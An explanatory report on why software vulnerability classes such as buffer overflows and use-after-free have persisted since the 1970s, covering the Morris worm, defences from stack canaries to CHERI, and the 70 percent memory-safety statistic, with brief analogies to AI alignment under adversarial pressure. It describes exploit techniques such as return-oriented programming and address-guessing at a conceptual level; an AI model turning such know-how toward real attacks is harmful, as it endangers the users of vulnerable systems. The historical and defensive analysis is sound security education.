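# Why the same kinds of software vulnerability have lasted for fifty years, and what that suggests about AI alignment

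## What a vulnerability class is and how one can end

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something its owner did not permit. Most vulnerabilities come from mistakes that programmers keep repeating in unrelated products, some of which go back half a century. One is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it set aside for some data. A buffer overflow helped the Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988, when programming languages that prevent the mistake already existed. Yet *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, published by MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the main public catalogs of flaws, still ranks the broader category of "out-of-bounds write" fifth among the most common and damaging software weaknesses and third among those that attackers actually use. This history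 may be relevant to AI systems, because people also search for inputs that make those systems fail.

### Bug, vulnerability, exploit

Suppose a paint program opens a picture file whose header gives the picture's size as 100 by 100 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, the program sets aside 30,000 bytes of memory, then copies in all the pixel data that follows the header. If the file holds 30,400 bytes of pixel data, the last 400 overwrite whatever is next in memory, because the programmer forgot to check that the data would fit. This is a bug, meaning behavior that the program's makers did not intend. With a damaged file, the most likely result is a crash.

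Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. A paint program that saves a slightly wrong shade of green has a bug, but no attacker gains anything from it. The overflow is a vulnerability because the neighboring memory may hold the address of the instructions that the program will run next, and whoever made the file chose those 400 bytes. Under the official glossary quoted by VulDB, a vulnerability database, a vulnerability must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means that an outsider can read what should be secret, change what should not be changed, or stop the system from working.

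The exploit is the crafted picture. Its extra bytes overwrite the stored address with a new one, and the program starts running instructions that the attacker hid among the pixels. Somebody still has to get the victim to open the file. A vulnerability does no harm until an attacker can reach and exploit it, as the engineering association IEEE points out. The example is invented, but Microsoft's October 2026 fixes included one for a Windows Paint flaw that let an attacker run code, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

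In practice, the line between a bug and a vulnerability is less clear than the definitions suggest. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, long held that a security bug is just another bug. In February 2024 the project took over the registration of its own vulnerabilities. Three or four senior engineers now review every change that goes into a stable release and register a vulnerability for each one that fixes a weakness. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, put the resulting rise in registered kernel vulnerabilities at about tenfold. The number rose because different people were deciding what to register, not because the kernel had become ten times worse.

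### What makes many flaws one class

A vulnerability class is the set of all vulnerabilities that share one underlying mistake. The faulty copying step in the paint program could also appear in a mail server or a video player, and those programs would have nothing in common except the missing comparison.

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* breaks a vulnerability down into a sequence of points in the code, with SQL injection as its example. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into, say, a search box. The program reads the text, checks it for dangerous characters but gets the check wrong, pastes it into a database command, and sends that command to the database, which runs the attacker's fragment as part of it. The paint program fits the same scheme. It reads the file, omits the comparison, copies the bytes, and some time later jumps to the overwritten address. The harm shows up late, often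 far from the error. The members of a class share the bad or missing check, and a common remedy has to act there.

Classes nest inside one another. An overflow in the part of memory called the heap is a special case of an out-of-bounds write, and MITRE sorts its entries into four levels of abstraction. (MITRE calls one of these levels "class", but this report uses the word more loosely, for a group at any level where one remedy fits all the members.) The choice of level can greatly change the statistics. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights*, the weakness for badly managed privileges accounts for 219 vulnerabilities on its own and 633 with its more specific sub-types included. Reclassifying the sub-types can therefore make a class appear to shrink by two thirds.

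### CVE, CWE, severity and zero-days

Two of the public catalogs have confusingly similar names. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which dates from 1999, gives each disclosed vulnerability its own identifier; the flaw in Windows Paint is CVE-2026-83844. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the kinds of mistake, 956 of them in the version that MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced in October, and a CVE entry ideally points to the CWE entry for its cause. Most CVEs also receive a severity rating, usually a score from 0 to 10 under a standard called CVSS, which estimates how bad exploitation would be, not whether anyone will attempt it. The kernel's engineers decline to assign a rating because severity depends on where the kernel is running. They also do not seem to prioritize fixes by the scores other people assign. Across 6,464 kernel CVEs, 58 percent of which had a score,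 Przymus and colleagues found almost no association between severity and the time a fix took. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker has issued a fix. Since 2021, the American cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, or KEV, which covers flaws observed in real attacks.

### Patching, mitigation and elimination

Defenders have three ways to respond to a class, and all of them turn up in every case from buffer overflows to AI models.

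The usual approach is to find single flaws and patch them. In the paint program, the patch is a line or two of code that compares the numbers and rejects the file. One such patch takes little work, but a large software maker needs thousands. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November 2026 alone and more than 5,100 over the year to that point, Hackaday reports. Customers then have to install the fixes, which sometimes break things. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed a recent run of corporate outages partly on the side effects of patches and configuration changes, according to International Business Times Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026). His company sells the alternative, which is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of his claim, but the risk is real enough that many firms test patches before they install them.

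Patching a flaw leaves the same mistake elsewhere in the program, along with the habits that will produce it again. It also leaves the flaw itself on every machine that never receives the patch. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) notes that in September 2026 about 41 percent of desktop Windows web traffic in India came from Windows 10, which now gets security fixes only for users who enroll in an extended program. Przymus and colleagues found that Linux developers fix newer kernels sooner, while older ones keep unresolved CVEs. Some devices will never get a patch. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) describes a supermarket refrigeration controller whose manufacturer stopped issuing fixes in March 2026. When the security company VulnCheck published flaws in it, the first attempt to exploit them came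 an hour and forty minutes after they appeared in the US national vulnerability database. Because machines stay unpatched, attackers can keep using old flaws for years. In the first week of September 2026, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock, decoy machines were still recording attempts to exploit flaws with CVE numbers from 2017, 2018 and 2019.

Mitigation is a looser term. NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the American standards institute, counts an ordinary coding change as mitigation. Here I use the word more narrowly, for a measure that leaves the flaw in place and makes it harder to exploit. For example, an operating system can load the parts of a program at random addresses each time it starts. The crafted picture still overflows the buffer and overwrites the stored address, but the attacker no longer knows which address to put there, and a wrong guess crashes the program.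 One change by the maker of the operating system protects many programs at once, including those with undiscovered flaws, and nobody has to rewrite them. The change takes some engineering work and sometimes slows programs down. The larger drawback comes later, when attackers adapt. A second flaw that lets them read memory past the end of a buffer can reveal the random addresses, and then the original exploit works again. Because the flaw can still be exploited with more skill and effort, a mitigation will deter an amateur more than an intelligence service.

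Class elimination is a change of language, interface or design that prevents programmers from writing the flaw by accident. If the paint program had been written in a memory-safe language, the language would have checked each write against the size of the buffer. The programmer could still forget the check, and the malformed picture might still make the program stop, but the attacker could not use it to run code. MITRE lists eliminating whole classes among the purposes of its annual ranking, and adds that dealing with vulnerabilities after release costs more.

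The drawbacks of eliminating a class come early, though. Somebody has to replace code that works, programmers have to learn new tools, and some programs run slower. The class can also persist in old code until somebody replaces it, and in the marked sections where a memory-safe language lets programmers switch off the checks. Every other class remains too. Programmers can forget to require a password in any language, and missing authentication is fourth on MITRE's list of exploited weaknesses.

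A made-up example shows how elimination differs from the other two responses. Suppose a large program contains 1,000 overflows, and each year its programmers add 100 new ones and find and fix a tenth of the existing ones. The total stays at 1,000 for as long as this continues. A mitigation makes those overflows less useful to attackers but doesn't reduce their number. If a new language prevents new overflows and the programmers keep fixing a tenth each year, the total falls to 900 after one year and about 350 after ten. In general, even a perfect remedy applied to all new code leaves old flaws that take years to remove.

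### Four meanings of persistence

That tail is one reason the statement "this class has lasted for fifty years" is ambiguous. It can mean that programmers still write the flaw, that researchers still find it, that attackers still exploit it, or that it still makes up a large share of all known flaws, and some of these can be true when others are not.

The number of flaws found in a year can easily differ from the number written that year, since a flaw found this year may date from any earlier year. By one of the counts cited in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), registered CVEs rose from 48,150 in all of 2025 to 97,664 by the middle of November 2026. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. A count of discoveries therefore depends on how hard people are looking as well as how many flaws there are to find, and it is weak evidence of whether this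 year's code is better than last year's.

The weaknesses that people find most often also differ from those that attackers exploit most often. MITRE ranks weaknesses by the number and severity of the CVEs they caused, once across 39,080 vulnerabilities from June 2024 to June 2025 and once across 182 that attackers had used.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Rank among all reported | Rank among exploited |
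|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | An attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser | 1 | 10 |
| SQL injection | User text becomes part of a database command | 2 | not in top 10 |
| Out-of-bounds write | The program writes outside the intended memory | 5 | 3 |
| Use-after-free | The program uses memory it has already given back | 7 | 2 |
| OS command injection | User text becomes a command to the operating system | 9 | 1 |

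The column of reported flaws makes web injection look like a far bigger problem than any other, while the column of exploited flaws puts memory errors and operating-system command injection at the top. Neither column gives the true ranking. The exploited column is based on a small sample, and MITRE warns that some attacks leave few traces for defenders to notice. Estimates of the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited also differ widely. Google puts it at 0.23 percent of those disclosed in 2026, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), while VulnCheck puts it at around 1.4 percent.

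A class's share of all vulnerabilities can stay the same while the number of flaws in that class changes. If a product has 1,000 vulnerabilities and 700 are memory errors, their share is 70 percent. If its makers halve every kind of flaw, 350 of the remaining 500 are memory errors, and the share is still 70 percent. The well-known finding that about 70 percent of serious vulnerabilities are memory-safety errors is therefore, on its own, compatible with a rising, steady or falling number of flaws.

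### Alignment and adversarial pressure

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations it wasn't trained for. A system is under adversarial pressure when an agent searches for inputs or situations that make it fail, so even very rare failures matter. If one picture file in a billion triggers the overflow, ordinary users will almost never encounter it, but an attacker will build that file on purpose. Similarly, an AI model that behaves well in nearly every ordinary conversation can fail when someone searches for the exceptions.

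Some software vulnerabilities lasted for decades after remedies were known. Whether that tells us how long alignment may take depends on what caused the delay. Software security and alignment both face persistent attackers, but they may not share the problem of old code. The Linux kernel alone has more than 40 million lines, which nobody can replace quickly, while AI developers replace their models every few months. On the other hand, computer security had its remedies early and was slow to apply them, and it is still an open question whether alignment has an equivalent of the memory-safe language. If it does not, alignment could take longer than the decades that buffer overflows lasted.

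## Buffer overflows from 1972 to hardware memory tagging

The textbook buffer overflow happens on the stack, the region of memory where a program keeps the working data of the functions it is running. When one function calls another, the processor saves a return address there, which marks where the caller will resume. Most machines place that address a little beyond the called function's own variables. Suppose a function sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name and receives a line of 32 bytes.

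| Position on the stack | Before the input arrives | After a 32-byte line |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 1–16 | Empty buffer for the name | First 16 bytes of the line |
| Bytes 17–24 | A housekeeping value of the caller | Next 8 bytes of the line |
| Bytes 25–32 | Return address | Last 8 bytes of the line |

Nothing unusual happens at first, and the function carries on with its work. When it finishes, the processor loads the return address and continues from there, without any check on how the address got there. Whoever sent the line has chosen that address. In the classic attack the line begins with machine instructions and ends with the address of the buffer itself, so the processor jumps into the buffer and runs the sender's instructions with all the privileges of the program. (Real attacks use larger buffers, since 16 bytes leave little room for instructions.)

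### What people knew by 1980

In 1972 a panel led by James P. Anderson reported to the US Air Force on the security of shared computers. One operating system had a routine that moved small amounts of data between a user's memory and the system's own. The panel wrote that the code "does not check the source and destination addresses properly" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008). A user could therefore overwrite part of the monitor, the core of the operating system, and "inject code into the monitor that will permit the user to seize control". The missing check and the result were much the same as in the later stack attack, though here the user supplied a bad address rather than an overlong line.

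The report also contains an early example of attackers going around a defense. Ordinary users of one Honeywell time-sharing system could program only in FORTRAN and BASIC. Testers who wanted to run machine code considered writing past the end of a FORTRAN array, but the language's run-time checks blocked that. They then noticed that the compiler treated a variable holding the target of a jump like any other integer. They filled an array with instructions, set such a variable to the array's address, and jumped there. The panel called patching known faults a futile way to reach the security the Air Force wanted, but it also thought replacing all the existing systems was infeasible.

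The remedy for out-of-bounds access was older than the report. In the early 1960s Tony Hoare designed a compiler for the language ALGOL 60 at the British manufacturer Elliott Brothers. The compiled programs checked every array index against the array's upper and lower bounds each time they used it, as Hoare recalled in his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (Hoare, 1980). Years later the company offered its customers an option to switch off the checks and gain speed, but they unanimously declined because they already knew how often the checks caught errors in production. Hoare noted with "fear and horror" that language designers and users still had not learned this lesson by 1980. In any respectable branch of engineering, he said, "failure to observe such elementary precautions would have long been against the law".

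Multics, a time-sharing operating system conceived in 1965 with security among its main goals, also largely avoided buffer overflows. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reports essentially none in the system's published history of security problems, and credits the programming language, PL/I, and several hardware features.

In PL/I, the main language of Multics, every string has a maximum length, and the compiled code cuts off anything that doesn't fit. In C, which later systems mostly used, a program can find the length of a string only by searching for the zero byte that ends it, and copying routines may continue until they reach one. Karger and Schell note that programmers have to work hard to avoid an overflow in C, while they would have had to work hard to write one in PL/I. The Multics hardware also marked data as non-executable, so a processor that jumped into a buffer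 would stop. Memory was divided into segments, and running past the end of one caused a fault instead of reaching the next. The stack grew upward, so an overflow usually ran into unused space instead of the function's own return address.

Bellovin (2006) thought the benefit of the upward stack was overrated, because a subroutine that overflows a buffer passed to it by its caller can still overwrite its own return address. Karger and Schell say only that the features made overflows much less likely. Multics also had far fewer users and attackers than a modern system, so its clean record is weaker evidence than the mechanisms behind it.

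The designers of Multics had mostly removed one class of vulnerability, but skilled attackers could still use others. In 1974 the same two men, then Air Force officers, had published an evaluation in which they broke into the system that way. They also planted a harmless trap door in the manufacturer's development system, and the manufacturer shipped it to the Pentagon.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the internet from a computer at MIT. One of its targets was finger, a service that let anyone look up whether a user was logged in and details such as the user's telephone number. The finger program read each request with a standard C function called gets, which copies a line into a buffer without checking whether it fits.

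The worm sent 536 bytes to the buffer, which held 512. *Insecure hardware (was Re: gets(3) nonsense)*, a Usenet post from that month, lists what the line contained: 400 filler characters, machine code for the VAX computer, a run of zeros, and a hand-made piece of stack with a new return address. When the finger program finished, the processor returned into the buffer and started a command shell for the worm. The code worked only on VAX machines, though Computer Archeology's *Morris Internet Worm* points out that Morris could have prepared versions for others. The worm also spread through a debugging feature in the mail program sendmail, guessed passwords, and machines that trusted each other's users.

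To stop administrators from blocking the worm with a false report of infection, Morris had it copy itself onto machines that already seemed infected about one time in seven. This rate was so high that copies piled up until the machines were unusable, and operators disconnected regional networks for days while they cleaned up. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines comes from a guess that the worm had reached a tenth of some 60,000 computers. Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped fight it, estimated only a couple of thousand.

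The maintainers of finger easily fixed it by replacing gets with fgets, which takes the size of the buffer and reads no more than it can hold. The US defense research agency DARPA funded a coordination center for network emergencies at Carnegie Mellon University, and a court sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine. None of this fixed the other C programs that failed to check the length of their input.

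Sixteen years after the Anderson report, the attack still surprised experts. Paul Vixie, an engineer at the computer maker DEC, called the finger bug "a big surprise" and the exploit "One Very Neat Trick", in a message reproduced in Appcanary's *A tale of two worms, three vulnerabilities, and one National Security Agency*. Secrecy may be part of the explanation. Karger and Schell had complained in 1974 that most reports of successful break-ins circulated under severe restrictions. Spafford (1988) left almost all source code out of his analysis of the worm because he worried about the state of the internet's defenses. According to the Shostack blog, defenses became widespread only after a writer called Aleph One explained the technique publicly in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in 1996. The timing fits, but the internet was also growing fast, which would have given defenders more reason to act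 anyway.

The Usenet post also contains a prediction, and both parts of it proved right. Another poster had doubted that separating code and data in hardware would have stopped the worm. Separation "would indeed have helped", according to the reply, "although it might not have made a similar attack impossible".

### Defenses and the answers to them

*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), a survey by László Szekeres, Mathias Payer, Tao Wei and Dawn Song, gave this history a common framework by modeling an attack as a chain of steps. First, the attacker makes a pointer (a stored memory address) refer to memory outside its object, or to an object that no longer exists. The program then writes through that pointer, changing something valuable, such as a return address, to a value the attacker has chosen. When the program uses the changed value, the attacker's code or command runs. Memory safety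 breaks the chain at its first steps. The defenses that became common after 1996 all break it later, so the attacker can still corrupt memory but has to find another way to use the corruption.

**Non-executable memory.** A patch for Linux made the stack non-executable in 1997, as Multics had done decades earlier, and Microsoft brought a similar protection to Windows in 2004. Instructions in the attacker's input no longer run, but attackers don't need to supply their own. Nearly every C program loads a library of standard functions, one of which runs any command it receives. An attacker can replace the return address with that function's address and arrange the bytes that follow so that the function receives the desired command. Solar Designer, who wrote the Linux patch, published an attack of this kind in 1997.

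In 2007 Hovav Shacham showed that even if the dangerous function were removed from the library, attackers could use much smaller pieces of existing code. They look for fragments of a few instructions that end in a return, and the overflow writes a list of the fragments' addresses onto the stack. Each fragment performs a small step, such as loading a number, and its return instruction takes the processor to the next address on the list. Shacham found enough fragments in an ordinary C library to carry out any computation. The technique, called return-oriented programming, injects no code, so non-executable memory does not stop it.

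**Stack canaries.** In 1998 Crispin Cowan and colleagues released StackGuard, a compiler that placed a known value, called a canary, between a function's variables and its return address. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala, 2026) dates canaries to 1999. In the table above, the canary would sit just after the buffer. Before returning, the function checks the canary and stops the program if the value has changed. Later versions use a random value, which an attacker who writes straight through the buffer cannot reproduce.

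A canary works only if the attacker has to overwrite it to reach anything useful and doesn't know its value. Neither condition always holds. An overflow may change a variable between the buffer and the canary. If that variable is a pointer and the program then writes through it, the write can go directly to the return address and leave the canary intact. A flaw that reveals nearby memory can also disclose the canary's value, which the attacker can then write back unchanged during the overflow. Stack canaries also don't protect buffers on the heap, where programs keep longer-lived data.

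**Address randomization.** Laramore and colleagues date this defense to 2001. The random loading addresses described earlier hide the location of the code that these attacks reuse, until a leak reveals it. On older 32-bit computers, attackers could also guess the location. In 2004, Shacham and colleagues tested a Linux system whose libraries could start at only 65,536 different places. The web server they attacked replaced each crashed process with a new one that had the same layout, so every wrong guess eliminated one possibility. Finding the right location should take about 33,000 guesses on average, and their attack took less than four minutes. The 64-bit computers that followed have far more possible addresses, which made guessing impractical in most cases and leaks more useful to attackers.

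Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed a defense called **control-flow integrity** in 2005. The compiler works out where each computed jump or return can legitimately go, and adds a check that stops the program if it is about to go anywhere else. Most fragments in a return-oriented attack start at places where no legitimate return would go. But the compiler often cannot tell which destinations are possible, and some versions grouped thousands of them together to save time. Attackers then built their chains from permitted destinations. A related protection, the shadow stack, keeps a second copy of the return addresses in protected memory and compares the two, which removes most of this imprecision for returns.

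Even perfect control-flow integrity would not stop every attack, because an attacker may not need to redirect the program. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) gives the example of a variable that records whether a user has logged in. If an overflow changes it to "true", the program follows one of its normal paths and lets the attacker in.

These defenses did make attacks harder. In 1988 a single overlong line was enough, while an exploit for a current phone or browser usually requires several vulnerabilities and considerable expert work. By 2008, working stack attacks had become hard to find, according to a post on Shostack's blog.

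Adding more protections to C has limits too. Laramore and colleagues combined several research tools, including Checked C, an extension of C that adds bounds checks, and memory allocators built to resist attacks. Their best combinations covered five of six categories of memory error, and those five account for 99.8 percent of the CVEs in the weaknesses they studied. But C with these protections ran between 1.5 and 4.5 times slower than equivalent programs in the memory-safe language Rust, and Rust was faster in seven of nine benchmarks. One pair of tools conflicted and made programs crash immediately. The tests used standardized tasks, so the figures may not apply to a large application.

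### From overflows to use-after-free

In a use-after-free, a program uses a pointer to memory it has already freed, so an attacker doesn't need an overlong input. Suppose a browser creates an object for a button on a web page, and the object contains the address of the function to run when somebody clicks. An attacker's script on the page deletes the button, and the browser frees its memory, but another part of the browser still has a pointer to it. The script then creates some text of the same size, and the memory allocator, which tends to reuse recently freed space, puts the text where the button was. When the browser follows the old pointer, it reads part of the attacker's text as the address of a function and jumps there.

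A bounds check would not catch this use-after-free, because the browser reads from a valid place inside an existing object. Canaries do not help either, since nothing crosses the end of a buffer. The error is that the browser uses the memory after the original object has been freed. Researchers therefore distinguish temporal errors like this one from spatial errors, such as overflows.

Attackers turned to temporal errors for several reasons. Canaries had made the simplest stack overflows less useful. Overflows are also relatively easy to find in a review because the buffer and the copying code are often close together, while the code that frees an object and the code that later uses it can be in different files by different programmers. Browsers were also a good target. They handle large numbers of short-lived objects, many of which contain addresses of functions, and they run scripts from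 strangers, who can decide what the browser creates and deletes and in what order.

One response is to change the memory allocator. MarkUs, which Laramore and colleagues tested, does not reuse freed memory until a search finds no remaining pointers to it. Another allocator, FFmalloc, never uses the same address twice, so an old pointer can never reach a new object. On a standard set of benchmarks, FFmalloc increased running time by only 2.3 percent but memory use by 61 percent. Few phone makers would accept that much extra memory use. Szekeres and colleagues had observed that protections that slow programs by more than roughly 10 percent are rarely widely adopted, and memory use is under similar pressure.

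### Tags and capabilities in hardware

The overhead of software checks on every memory access is usually far above that limit. In *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) found that these checks slowed lookups in the database LevelDB by up to 79 percent. A processor can do much of the same checking alongside its normal work.

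Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, or MTE, divides memory into blocks of 16 bytes and gives each block a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15. Every pointer carries a tag in otherwise unused bits of the address. When the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the tags and reports a fault if they differ. An allocator can give neighboring objects different tags, so an overflow from one into the next causes a fault. It can also change the tag when it frees an object, so the old pointer to the deleted button no longer matches. MTE thus covers both spatial and temporal errors, but it doesn't detect an overflow between fields of the same object, because the whole object has one tag.

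The other weakness is the small number of tags. If an allocator reserves tag 0 for freed memory and picks among the other 15 at random, an old pointer will match a new object one time in 15. A criminal who tries an exploit that relies on such a match on a million phones would get past the check on about 67,000 of them, and the other 933,000 would record a fault that may lead the maker to the flaw. An intelligence service that wants to reach one particular phone unnoticed would find those odds much less attractive. If the exploit has to match two independent tags, the chance falls to one in 225.

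This protection depends on the attacker not knowing the tags. Juhee Kim and colleagues showed in *TikTag* (2024) that an attacker could learn them on an existing Arm chip, with a success rate above 95 percent, by observing instructions that the processor ran ahead of time. Apple accounted for such leaks in Memory Integrity Enforcement, which it introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. The system combines an enhanced form of MTE with allocators that keep different types of data apart, and it protects the kernel and dozens of system processes by default. Apple reports that its attack team could not get older exploit chains to work again under the new protection, which is encouraging, though the test was not independent.

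Meignan--Masson and colleagues, who had no product to sell, measured MTE's overhead, not its resistance to attack. They adapted six database systems to MTE on a commercially available server. The typical slowdown was 10 percent or less, with about 1 percent for Redis, 7 percent for LevelDB, and at most 6 percent for MySQL. Reads slowed very little. Writes slowed more because this processor had to fetch the existing tag before each one, which nearly tripled how often it failed to find data in its cache. MySQL has about four million lines of C and C++, and the port added 56 lines and removed 5. With little work and a small slowdown, MTE can improve old code that nobody is going to rewrite.

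CHERI, a research design for processors, gives stronger guarantees but requires more changes. It replaces each 64-bit pointer with a 128-bit capability, which contains the address, the limits of the memory the pointer may reach, and what the program may do there. An additional bit marks the capability as valid. Ordinary writes cannot set this bit, and writing ordinary data over a capability clears it. A program can derive a new capability only by narrowing an existing one. The processor would stop the copy of Morris's 536-byte line at the first byte past the buffer. Even if the line reached the return address, the new address would not be marked valid, and the processor would not jump to it. An attacker cannot get past this check by guessing, because it does not rely on a secret. Temporal errors need an extra mechanism that revokes old capabilities after the program frees the memory.

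The same study ran CHERI on Morello, Arm's prototype processor. Redis slowed down by only 5 percent, but LevelDB slowed down by 53 percent on average. In the worst small test, operations on a queue shared between two threads took more than nine times as long. Capabilities are twice the size of ordinary pointers, so fewer fit in the cache. Some programs also manipulate pointers as plain numbers, which destroys the capability, so programmers have to find and change that code. MySQL never ran because it depends on the cryptographic library OpenSSL, which had no suitable CHERI version. Morello is a four-core research machine, and a commercial design might well do better, but most of the measured slowdowns are far above the level at which, by the 2013 survey's estimate, protections stop spreading.

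Schreyer asked instead whether an attacker could break CHERI's guarantees by disturbing the hardware. In an emulator, she flipped single bits in capabilities and made the processor skip individual checks. One or two well-placed faults were enough to make buffer overflows, use-after-free and return-address hijacking possible again. She could place each fault exactly, so an attacker with a real chip would need at least as many. None of her exploits worked without a fault, and CHERI's designers don't promise protection against physical attacks.

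## The finding that 70 percent of serious vulnerabilities are memory-safety errors

Advocates of memory-safe languages, and of hardware such as MTE and CHERI, usually cite the finding that about 70 percent of serious vulnerabilities are memory-safety errors. *Switch to memory safe languages, NSA urges developers* (Tech Newsday, 2022) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used a version of this figure in 2022 when it urged developers to consider dropping C and C++. The figure comes from several counts, most of which covered a single company's products, and they did not all count the same thing.

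### Where the number comes from

Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, presented the best-known count at the company's BlueHat conference in February 2019. About 70 percent of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft had fixed and given a CVE from 2006 to 2018 were memory-safety errors, and the share hardly changed from year to year. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) repeated the figure that July and traced the errors to the company's C and C++ code. Two days later, Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) added that the share had stayed almost the same despite code review, training and static analysis, which searches source code for errors without running it.

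The word "serious" fits the count by Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, but not Microsoft's, which was not limited to severe flaws. Chromium's *Memory safety* covers 912 bugs since 2015 that the project rated high or critical and that affected the version ordinary users run. Around 70 percent were memory-safety errors, and half of those were use-after-free. A headline on Slashdot's *Chrome* soon left out the restriction to severe bugs and gave the figure as 70 percent of "all security bugs" in the browser. In slides from the same year, Miller (2020) put the share among high-severity Chrome flaws at about 60 percent, so the result depends on the sample even for one product and one level of severity.

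Besides overflows and use-after-free, Miller's categories include type confusion, in which a program treats an object as a different kind of object, and the use of memory before the program has stored a value there. Miller ranks out-of-bounds access on the heap first and use-after-free second, followed by these two. Stack corruption, which the Morris worm relied on, is not in the top four. So the kinds of memory error Microsoft had to fix changed, even though the overall share stayed steady at 70 percent.

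Microsoft's examples show how such errors get past careful programmers. In one flaw in its Edge browser, the code correctly checked a position in a string, but a later step could change the string's length, so the copy that followed could write out of bounds. Microsoft fixed this by moving the check closer to the copy, but warned that a small reorganization of the code could bring the flaw back. Miller's slides also mention a memory-safety vulnerability that he himself introduced into the Windows kernel in 2016.

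The blog post *Memory Unsafety in Apple's Operating Systems* (2019) attributes at least two thirds of the vulnerabilities it examined to memory-unsafe languages, including 67 of the 76 (88 percent) in one subset. Mozilla's often-quoted 74 percent has a much narrower basis. According to *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, it is the share of security bugs that Rust would have prevented in one component of Firefox, the code that styles web pages.

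Memory-safety errors make up a similar share of exploited flaws. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) cites 72 percent for zero-days over 12 years. CPO Magazine's *New CISA/NSA Joint Report Reiterates Call for Memory-Safe Languages* cites 75 percent from Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days. One likely reason is that attackers want to run their own code, which memory errors often allow. According to the post on Apple, logic errors rarely do, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

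These percentages also depend on which products defenders watch. Command injection came first in MITRE's ranking of exploited weaknesses, which draws on all kinds of software.

### Lower counts elsewhere

Hassler and colleagues state that memory errors cause over 70 percent of vulnerabilities in critical software and a third of all recorded CVEs. Both figures can be true because much software is written in languages that already prevent memory errors. A company that builds websites in Java or Python still has plenty of security problems, but we can learn almost nothing about them from a count of flaws in Windows.

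The share also varies widely among C and C++ programs. In *Memory Error Detection in Security Testing*, Imtiaz and Williams (2021) looked up the CVEs of ten such projects and found matching entries for seven.

| Project, from highest share to lowest | Memory-related share, rounded | CVEs in the study period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | 76% | 33 |
| Linux | 45% | 3,144 |
| Thunderbird | 45% | 940 |
| LibreOffice | 40% | 40 |
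| Firefox | 36% | 1,731 |
| Samba | 30% | 138 |
| Kodi | 0% | 3 |

Their summary figure of 40 percent is the median of the seven projects. It comes directly from the office suite LibreOffice, where 16 of 40 CVEs were memory-related. Adding up all the projects gives a similar result, about 42 percent, but many of the CVEs counted under Linux were not in Linux. The researchers found patches for 592 of the 1,427 memory-related CVEs filed under Linux, and most of the others were in separate products, such as Flash Player.

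The definition of a memory error doesn't explain why Imtiaz and Williams found a lower share than Microsoft. They also counted memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Miller's categories leave these out, so the wider definition should have raised the share.

Severity probably explains part of the gap between 36 percent for all of Firefox's CVEs and 70 percent for Chrome's severe bugs. In the seven projects, memory-related CVEs had a median score of 9.3 out of 10 under the newer version of CVSS, compared with 6.6 for the rest. Of the 396 CVEs with a published exploit script, 59 percent were memory-related. Memory-related flaws therefore make up a larger share of the flaws that attackers can use most easily than of all flaws.

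The share was even lower in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs* classified 12 of 42 security fixes from about two years of official patches, or 29 percent, as memory errors. That is less than half the share that Microsoft or Mozilla reported. Among all 77 serious bugs, including those that affected only reliability, the share was 32 percent. The analysis suggests that OpenBSD's developers may be better at avoiding the dangers of C, but warns that it is too small for firm conclusions. Its author was not an OpenBSD developer and judged each flaw from its patch alone.

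Another reason for caution about the OpenBSD figure is that five of the 42 security fixes worked around newly discovered flaws in processors, such as Meltdown. Without those five fixes, the memory-safety share would have been 32 percent instead of 29, although OpenBSD's programmers would have made the same number of memory errors.

### The arithmetic of a share

Suppose a product has 100 vulnerabilities, 70 of which are memory errors. Over the next few years, the number of other vulnerabilities rises from 30 to 70, perhaps because the company adds a web service or hires people to look for faulty permission checks. Memory errors now make up 70 of 140 vulnerabilities, or 50 percent, even though there are as many of them as before.

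The company could also have reached 50 percent by eliminating 40 of its 70 memory errors and leaving the other 30 flaws alone. Its customers would be much safer in that case, but a chart of percentages would look the same. To tell the two cases apart, we need the number of memory errors, and preferably also the amount of code and how hard people searched it.

A constant share is just as hard to interpret, because memory errors' share of vulnerabilities also stays level when tools reduce every kind of flaw by the same percentage. Microsoft argued that tools and guidance were "demonstrably not preventing" memory errors because the share had stayed level for over a decade, but the share alone doesn't show that.

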